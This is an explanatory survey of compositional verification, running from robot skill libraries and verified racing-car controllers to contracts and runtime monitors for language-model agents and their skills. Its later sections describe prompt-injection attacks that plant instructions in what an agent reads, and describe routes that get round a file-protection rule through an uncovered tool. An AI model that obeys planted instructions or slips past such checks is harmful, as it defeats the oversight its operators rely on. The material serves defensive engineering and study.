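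The experiment most relevant to a skill library used four mazes that arranged the same six rooms differently. The first maze required three new skills. The second reused two of them and required one more. By the fourth, the planner already had every skill it needed and predicted, before the robot ran in that maze, that the combination would meet the 95% requirement.

This reuse depended on a narrow interface. At each handover the robot had to be within half a metre of a marked point and moving at no more than half a metre per second, and nothing else about the past mattered. Neary and colleagues also changed each policy's observations to give the robot's position relative to the start of that policy's room. A room therefore looked the same wherever it appeared, though rooms in real homes differ much more.

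### Certificates that cover every start state

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, avoid the problem with averages. They train each policy together with a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets these conditions:

1. V is never negative, and it is at most 1 in every start state.
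2. V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number greater than 1.
3. Until the system reaches its target or an unsafe state, each step lowers the expected value of V by at least a fixed amount.

Since V can't fall below zero, the expected decrease can't continue forever, so the system eventually reaches either the target or an unsafe state. It can reach an unsafe state only if V rises from at most 1 to at least λ. The expected value of V never increases, so the probability that V rises that far is at most 1/λ. A certificate with λ = 100 proves a success rate of at least 99% from every start state, which the sequence bound requires. Žikelić and colleagues prove that the same certificate implies a tighter bound, which helps when a task has many steps.

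One method turns a task into a graph whose edges are simpler tasks, each of which requires reaching one region while avoiding another. It trains a policy for an edge only when it needs one, then combines the policies. The graph can't contain cycles, so it can't represent a robot that retries a grasp as many times as necessary. A prototype solved complex tasks with guarantees in a simulation of nine rooms with random disturbances. The experiments showed that dividing the tasks was necessary.

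A certificate requires more knowledge than 300 test runs do. It needs a mathematical model of how the system moves and how disturbances are distributed, and a verifier has to prove that the third condition holds throughout a region of states. If the model has the wrong friction for a cup, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot.

Related certificates may also work for components that run in parallel. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* gives rules for combining the certificates but leaves practical implementation to future work.

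### A racing car on any track

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, proved a stronger guarantee for a simulated model racing car. The car never hits a wall on any track built from five kinds of segment (a straight, two 90-degree turns and two 120-degree turns), whatever their order or number. The proof leaves no chance of failure within the model, so the guarantee doesn't weaken on longer tracks.

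Each segment has an entry region and an exit region. A verifier proves that the car reaches the exit region without crashing from every point in the entry region, and each exit region fits inside the entry region of the next segment. Because any segment can follow any other, they all share one very small entry region. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the car must enter between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall, pointing within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. The final proof used slightly larger regions to allow for the verifier's approximations.

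A program finds these regions by simulation. If a run starts in an entry region and finishes outside the exit region, the program enlarges the exit region to include the finishing point, then enlarges the next entry region to match. If a region would have to include a start that led to a crash, the search fails. The simulations only suggest regions, and the verifier then has to prove they work for points no run has tried. Ivanov and colleagues went through training and verification three or four times, with different training rewards, before a proof succeeded.

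The paper reports no time for verifying a whole track at once. Existing tools couldn't handle such long runs, and none of the single networks trained on one example track completed a lap safely.

The case for reuse is weaker for the car because a separate network has to classify the segment the car is in, since the controller receives only laser distance measurements. Ivanov and colleagues don't assume that the classification is right, so the proof for each segment has to cover this network and every controller it might select by mistake. Adding a sixth kind of segment would probably mean retraining the network and then repeating all the existing proofs. Telling the car which kind of segment it is in would avoid this. Similarly, in a skill library, either a planner could specify the current skill or a network could infer it.

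### Where the computing time went

Ivanov and colleagues split the entry region into small pieces and verified each one separately, because the verifier's approximation errors grow quickly when it starts from a larger region.

| Segment | Pieces | Average hours per piece | Of which in the neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 5.8 | 0.31 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 7.1 | 0.35 |
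| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.2 | 0.58 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 11.4 | 0.53 |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Straight, repeated part | 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The total is about 36,500 hours. On their 80-core machine, that would take 19 days if each piece occupied one core.

Verification took so long mainly because of the number of uncertain quantities. The controller acts only ten times a second, so the car can be up to a quarter of a metre into a new segment before the controller responds. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed 20 pieces, and the four turns together took 208 hours to verify. Including the delay added another uncertain quantity. Each turn then needed fifty times as many pieces, each piece took about three or four times as long, and the total time for the turns rose by a factor of 175.

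Verification time grows exponentially with the number of laser rays, so the experiments used 21 rays instead of the sensor's 1,081. Whenever a ray might hit either of two walls, the verifier has to follow both possibilities. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours to verify.

The size of the networks mattered much less, since analysing them took only about 5% of the time, but each controller had just two layers of 64 neurons. Larger networks can exhaust a verifier's memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) addresses this by applying assume-guarantee reasoning inside a single network, dividing the check into smaller problems and refining the assumptions that connect them. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou, 2023) divides the proof that a controlled system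 preserves an invariant. In case studies, this gave results in seconds where verification had taken hours or given no result. Both methods could make the proof for one skill feasible, but they don't reduce the number of skills that need proofs.

Even with these improvements, none of the experiments above verifies a network nearly as large as those in current robots. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that deep learning now powers increasingly general robots, and the complexity that makes their policies capable also makes it hard to be confident in them.

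When a proof fails, retraining the policy may change its behavior everywhere, so the whole policy may need to be checked again. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair the old policy instead. Their controllers divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each. When the verifier finds a possible crash, a program searches backwards for a point where a different action would have prevented it. This point may be several steps before the crash, since a car may already be going too fast to stop in time. The program then changes the action only in the cells where it needs to.

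Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure terminates and that any controller it successfully repairs passes verification. The procedure repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks: cruise control, docking and driving. In a skill library, a proof that doesn't involve the changed cells could remain valid after a repair. But the number of cells could grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

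### Skills that run side by side

The sequence bound doesn't cover components that run at the same time. Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues developed assume-guarantee rules for that case, in which the assumptions and guarantees are themselves statements about probability. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* illustrates them with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

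1. The sender has a collision with probability below 10%.
2. If collisions have probability below 10%, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 80%.
3. If the broadcast has probability at least 80%, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 70%.

Together these show that the message arrives with probability at least 70%. Multiplying the three figures would be wrong, because each guarantee already allows for the failures its assumption permits.

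When some probabilities are unknown parameters, such as the chance that a sensor misreads, the paper's extension of the rules gives a single proof that covers every value in a chosen range. Parameters make checking a whole system much harder. With known probabilities, a model checker can often find the chance of reaching a given state in polynomial time, but deciding whether some parameter values meet a requirement is at least NP-hard. Dividing the system could therefore save more time here than when the probabilities are known. The paper also shows how to prove, one component at a time, that a result only gets worse as a parameter rises, so that only the parameter's highest value needs checking. These results are theoretical, and how much time they save on real systems is still unknown.

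*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses contracts to train the components. In one example, a grid of nine road junctions, each set of traffic lights has to keep congestion below a limit, and the traffic at each junction depends on its neighbours. Neighbouring controllers rely on each other's contracts, so the reasoning is circular and needs induction over time to be sound.

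Each controller trains in a game against an opponent that controls the neighbouring junctions and may behave as badly as their contracts allow. The success probabilities from these games combine into a lower bound on the probability that the whole network succeeds. The bound may be pessimistic, since real neighbours rarely behave that badly.

The method reduces training because each learner deals with a much smaller set of states and identical components share one policy. A library of different skills would benefit only from the smaller sets of states. Kazemi and colleagues also tried the method on room heating and on several robots in a grid. The controllers have to know how far their neighbours have progressed towards their goals, so the interface has to carry that information at every step. Without such an approximation, finding the best controllers that see only part of the system is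 NP-hard for a fixed number of steps and undecidable when there is no limit.

### Assumptions about perception

A contract can describe a start state by its position and speed, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show an aircraft in the middle of a taxiway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore places the assumption on the image network's outputs. The analysis leaves out the network, treating it as the environment, and computes the weakest assumption for the rest of the system.

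Suppose, as a simplified case, that a taxiway has a left, a centre and a right lane. A network reports the aircraft's lane, and the controller steers one lane to the right after a report of "left", one lane to the left after "right", and straight on after "centre". Of the nine combinations of true and reported lane, six are mistakes, but only two send the aircraft off the taxiway: a report of "left" when the aircraft is in the right lane, and a report of "right" when it is in the left lane.

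Engineers can test this assumption by counting how often the network makes the two dangerous mistakes on images for which they know the true lane. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because a network that is right 99% of the time might regularly make dangerous mistakes that a network with 90% accuracy never makes.

The count is also an average over the test images, and the network may do much worse in fog. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore divides a task into scenarios and treats perception separately in each. For a model racing car, each kind of track segment is a scenario, and the car fails if it doesn't reach the end of the segment within 30 steps. The controller is safe on any sequence of segments if perception is perfect, so any risk in the model comes from perception errors.

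Monitoring is harder than testing because the true lane is unknown while the aircraft is moving. If the aircraft starts in the centre and always moves exactly as commanded, a monitor can work out the lane from the reports alone. It only has to check that the numbers of "left" and "right" reports never differ by more than one. A second "left" in a row at the start would steer the aircraft off the right-hand edge, so the monitor must step in before the controller acts on it. If wind can push the aircraft sideways, the monitor can no longer work out the lane from the count and needs another source of information.

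In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend pairing such monitors with a simple, verified controller that takes over when a check fails. Safety then depends on the monitor and the backup, which are much easier to verify than a large network. But if the backup just stops the aircraft, the skill hasn't reached its end state, so frequent interventions would keep the system safe while lowering the success probability in the skill's contract.

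For outputs such as distances, Zheng and colleagues suggest contracts with statistical error bounds. One technique, conformal prediction, measures a network's errors on a set of labelled examples and chooses a margin that covers, say, 99% of those errors. The error on a new example of the same kind will then fall within the margin with about the same probability. This probability is again an average, although margins that vary with the situation make it more informative. It applies to each image separately. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 600 a minute, so a 99% bound allows about six errors outside the margin every minute. Whether a skill can tolerate six depends on when they occur, and errors in consecutive images may well have the same cause.

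## Language-model agents and open-ended interfaces

A language-model agent works by writing text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. An agent's skills are usually packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The robot in the maze had to pass on only a position and a speed within set limits, but an agent's skill may pass a file or several paragraphs of prose to the next skill.

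### A summary sent by email

Suppose one skill summarises a document and passes the summary to another, which emails it to a list of people. An engineer might want the handover to meet five conditions.

| Handover condition | How a program could check it |
|---|---|
| Every recipient is on an approved list | Compare the addresses |
| The summary has at most 2,000 characters | Count them |
| The summary is plain text with no attachments | Check the data type |
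| The summary is faithful to the document | No agreed formal definition |
| The text carries no instruction to the emailing agent | No agreed formal definition |

The conditions on recipients, size and type suit assume-guarantee reasoning well. If the summarising skill guarantees at most 1,500 characters and the emailing skill assumes at most 2,000, the two are compatible on size. Any other summariser with the same guarantee can replace the first without a new proof about the emailing skill.

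Faithfulness is harder because it depends on what the reader needs. A lease summary that omits one clause may be fine for a colleague but seriously misleading for a lawyer. A program can check some signs of faithfulness, such as whether every figure in the summary appears in the document, but a summary can pass that check and still misstate what the figures refer to.

The condition about instructions is also hard to define precisely. The minutes of a meeting may record the decision "send the budget to the auditors by Friday", and a faithful summary should repeat it. Whether the emailing agent treats that sentence as information or as a request depends on how it interprets the text, not only on the wording. The two conditions can also conflict, since a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would make this summary less faithful.

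### Too many messages

The algorithms that learn assumptions need a finite list of interface actions. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^800 possible 200-word texts, too many to list individually, so someone has to group them by deciding which differences matter.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) groups messages using predicates, which are yes/no tests that a program can run on each tool call. A predicate might test whether the agent called a certain tool, an amount is within a limit, or the user has a certain permission. The paper's tool, ContrAgent, uses contracts written in temporal logic over these predicates. One contract requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. A request to refund $50 violates the contract regardless of how the agent justifies it.

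Using n true-or-false predicates reduces the unlimited set of messages to at most 2^n combinations of answers. That number still grows exponentially, as the number of contract variants does, and twenty predicates give about a million combinations. ContrAgent avoids listing the combinations by updating each formula one event at a time.

Grouping also loses information, because two messages with the same results on every test are equivalent under the contract. If the tests cover only recipients, size and type, a faithful summary and a misleading one can have identical results.

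### Conditions without an agreed meaning

Even when a condition has a clear meaning, it is easy to make mistakes when writing it formally. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. A proof based on a mistranslated condition can be valid and still not prove what was intended. Xiao and colleagues have a language model draft the formulas, then translate each one back into ordinary language for a person to review.

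No formula correctly defines what makes a summary faithful. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) lets the parties to a contract appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its recorded verdict. A proof can then use the verdict to show that the expert approved the summary, but this doesn't establish that the summary is faithful.

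Engineers can count an image network's mistakes about which lane an aircraft is in because the aircraft has a definite position, but two careful people can read the same document and disagree about whether a summary of it is faithful.

A condition can sometimes check where information came from instead of what it means. For example, ContrAgent can check whether an address came from a document or from the user, rather than judge whether a text contains an instruction. It blocks a message to an address that came only from the document, unless the task allows that recipient. Xiao and colleagues tested this rule by replaying recorded attacks on 22 language models, in which someone had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The rule reduced the attacks' success rate from 18% to 5.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. It relied on the benchmark's information about which recipients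 each task allows, which an engineer would have to supply in a real system.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, would like contracts to tolerate small errors. If the environment slightly violates an assumption, the guarantee should weaken slightly instead of lapsing. This requires a measure of how far a behaviour is from an acceptable one. Engineers can measure distances in time or voltage, but Bensalem and colleagues know of no adequate measure for meaning. Counting changed words would not work, for example, because adding "not" can reverse what a sentence says.

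### Influences the contract omits

An agent can often affect the same thing through several tools. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, tested this in Deep Agents, an open-source agent system. They set a rule that stopped the built-in file tools from changing a protected file, but the rule didn't cover a more general tool that could also change it. When they also required approval for each use of the general tool, the file stayed unchanged and the skill could still produce its report. As with the shared battery, a contract about one route to a resource proves little if the model leaves out the others.

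Combining skills can create influences that neither skill has alone. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines pairs of individually safe skills that a scanner flagged as risky together, and estimates that about one in five of the flagged cases is a real risk. In the email example, one skill may acceptably read private documents and another may acceptably send messages outside the organisation. But to keep private text inside, the handover has to record that the text came from a private document, and the emailing skill's contract has to take this into account.

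Engineers can also leave out whole requirements. Xiao and colleagues applied their contracts to 5,435 recorded runs in which an agent had broken a customer-service procedure, and the contracts caught about 75% of them. Giving the tool perfect answers for its most influential predicate raised the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the contracts missed the rest because of gaps in what they covered, since the tests themselves were accurate.

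### Components that change after the proof

People and agents can revise the text of a skill's instructions at any time, and a provider may replace the language model that reads it. Bensalem and colleagues point out that when the model changes, the structure of their contracts stays the same, but someone has to re-estimate every probability from new runs.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes storing each skill together with the evidence for its proof. The software that runs the agent repeats the checks whenever it loads the skill. If someone has changed what the skill's scripts can do, the new results no longer match the stored ones, and the skill loses its verified status. Replacing the language model doesn't affect this proof, because Metere assumes that the model may request anything.

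A contract can also stop applying when an unedited skill is moved to another system. Xia and colleagues report that a skill can list the tools it expects to use, and that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two coding agents, can treat this list as permission to use those tools without asking. In their Deep Agents tests, the same list had no effect on permissions. An engineer who moves a skill therefore has to check how the new system interprets its declarations.

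### What one can prove before a skill runs

Metere's method aims to prove that a skill uses only the kinds of access it has declared, such as reading files in one folder or contacting one website. It has three parts:

1. An analysis of the skill's scripts works out every kind of access they could use, without running them.
2. The program that carries out tool calls accepts only the declared kinds.
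3. A search looks for any session, up to a fixed number of tool calls, in which something changed without a matching approved entry in the log.

The worked example is a skill that fetches and summarises web pages. Its declaration listed contacting one group of websites and reading from a cache folder, but the analysis found that its script also wrote to that folder. After the operator declared the writes too, a solver found no violation in any session of up to 100 calls.

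This proof covers access but not content, so a skill that invented all its summaries could pass. Metere's argument also supports a slightly weaker claim than intended: that the skill never uses an undeclared kind of access. Metere's definition counts every kind of access the language model requests, including requests the software refuses, and the method does not prevent such requests.

The published software is simpler than the theory. It searches the scripts for text patterns, whereas the soundness proof assumes a full program analysis, and it lists possible sessions one by one instead of using a solver. Listing them can't reproduce the result in the worked example, because with three declared kinds of access there are 4^100, or about 10^60, sequences of 100 calls. Metere gives ten kinds of access and eight calls as a practical size, which is about 200 million sequences.

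*Lean4Agent* (2026) uses the proof language Lean to check whether the steps of an agent's workflow are consistent with one another under stated assumptions. Across two benchmarks and five language models, workflows that passed did about 12% better on average than those that failed. This suggests the check catches real mistakes, although better-designed workflows might also be more likely to pass. Passing the check doesn't show that the assumptions hold when the agent runs.

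Ciliberto and colleagues prove a theorem about reusing proofs for modules, which package tools together with guarantees about them. For example, one proof might show that a payment module records every payment instruction before sending it, and another that a booking module stores only genuine responses from the booking service. A new system can reuse both proofs if running either module never causes a change that the other module's proof rules out. Each new combination of modules needs its own compatibility check.

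Adding a link between modules requires further checks. Suppose a travel system adds a register that links each booking to its payment. The old booking tool never touches the register, but a cancellation can make an entry false if the entry means that the room is reserved. Cancelling does no harm if the entry means only that the hotel once issued a confirmation. The module proofs remain valid in both cases, but someone has to check whether any existing tool can make a register entry false.

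### Probabilities for what remains

An engineer who can't prove that summaries are always faithful might settle for a probability that they are, as with robot skills. Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three layers of checks, each with its own probabilistic contract. One layer compares the plan with the user's wishes and the applicable policies before the agent observes the world. Another confirms that the system is approved to work in the current situation. The last controls the actions as they happen.

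They argue, without experimental evidence, that no single layer can do all three checks because the information for them becomes available at three different times. A single program that ran a separate check at each of those times would also fit this argument, and they would count it as three layers.

If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then all of them hold together with probability at least

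> p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

For 99%, 98% and 97%, the bound is 94%. It holds even if the layers don't fail independently. Multiplying the probabilities gives the exact answer if each one is the chance that a layer works given that the earlier layers did.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* gives another formula, which adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the bound above, but the result isn't a valid lower bound. Suppose all three layers fail together 1% of the time and otherwise all work. The simple bound gives 97%, and adding 1% for each of the three pairs gives 100%, but the true probability is 99%. Bensalem and colleagues themselves note that simultaneous failures are a particular concern when several layers use the same language model.

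Estimating the probabilities is also unsolved. The same instruction can lead to different plans each time, and each step of a run depends on the earlier ones, so the usual formulas for independent samples don't apply. The contracts don't cover messages between agents either. If the summarising and emailing skills belonged to two different agents, the handover between them would have no bound.

### Checking contracts during a run

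A monitor has to establish only that an assumption holds in the current run, whereas a proof made beforehand has to cover every possible run. ContrAgent checks each tool call before it runs, blocks any call that would break a contract, and gives the agent the reason. Its report also distinguishes a failed assumption, such as a service returning invalid authorisation, from an agent breaking its guarantee.

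If the monitor blocks every violating call in time, the agent and monitor together satisfy the guarantee, whatever the language model does. An engineer can then treat the two as one component and use its guarantee in an ordinary proof about the rest of the system. This works for safety properties over tool calls, as long as the agent software reports every call correctly. For a liveness property such as "the agent eventually sends a confirmation", ContrAgent can only remind the agent and record a failure if the session ends without a confirmation.

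Xiao and colleagues tested live monitoring on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written procedures. They used 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The table gives average results with one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
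| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent completed fewer of the permitted tasks, 68%, because the agent was less capable.

These procedures mostly concern permissions, limits and the order of steps, which predicates express well. Dantas and colleagues describe a less encouraging study of agents that carry out transactions. A safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly. This is compatible with the SOPBench result, because SOPBench counts refusing a forbidden task as a success, while the transaction study counted only tasks the agent finished. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating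 for certainty, because each depends on one or two studies in narrow areas.

With monitoring, a library of skills needs checks during each run instead of a proof for each new combination. The same contracts apply to any skill that uses the same tools, and in another of Xiao and colleagues' benchmarks the checks added only 0.16 milliseconds per call. But an engineer may discover only in use that the monitor blocks a new combination every time, whereas a proof would reveal the conflict before the first run. The monitor also has to check an email's recipients before the agent sends it, because nobody can recall the email afterwards.

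Few agent systems check contracts for individual skills yet. Xia and colleagues describe a design in which a separate checker compares the record of a run with the skill's own criteria, then reports whether the skill passed, failed, or left inconclusive evidence. They looked for such checking in the documentation of eight systems. Two supported it through optional workflows, three supported part of it, and they found no evidence of it in the other three. They also warn that weak criteria give little assurance, while rigid ones reject sensible behaviour that their author didn't foresee.

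### Narrowing the interface

Engineers can also redesign a component so that it needs a weaker assumption. In the email example, an instruction in the summary matters only because a language model reads the summary before sending it. Suppose instead that the user picks the recipients from an approved list, and an ordinary program copies the summary into the message. The program doesn't interpret the text, so nothing in the summary can change who receives it. The emailing skill no longer needs the condition about instructions, and a program can check its remaining assumptions, which concern recipients, size and type.

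The same approach works for payments, bookings and file changes if each action takes typed values, such as an amount below a limit or an account from a list. BMC-Agent's contracts benefit from this structure because program functions already exchange typed values. With fewer possible messages, engineers can also write shorter assumptions and check new combinations faster.

The restriction has to cover the contents of an action as well as its name. Metere calculates that one tool call from a skill with three declared kinds of access can convey at most two bits, because it has four possible outcomes, the three kinds and a refusal. But this counts only the kind of access. If one of the three is sending email, the body of the message can convey thousands of characters.

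Narrowing the interface makes the skill less general. A program that accepts only a list of recipients and a block of text can't follow a request such as "send this to whoever asked for it, and make it friendlier for the client". Each new kind of request needs another field, contract and round of checks. People use language models largely because the models can handle requests nobody planned for, and a fixed input format removes much of that benefit.

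A narrower interface doesn't make the summary faithful either. A stricter summarising skill could fill in a form with dates, amounts and decisions, each supported by a quotation. A program could then check that every quotation occurs in the document, but not whether the skill had left out the most important decision.

A reasonable compromise is to let agents read and draft freely but require typed, checked requests for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending, paying and deleting. The number of contracts then depends on how many such actions the agents can take. Adding a skill that only drafts text requires no new contracts. An unfaithful summary could still go out, but only to people on the approved list.
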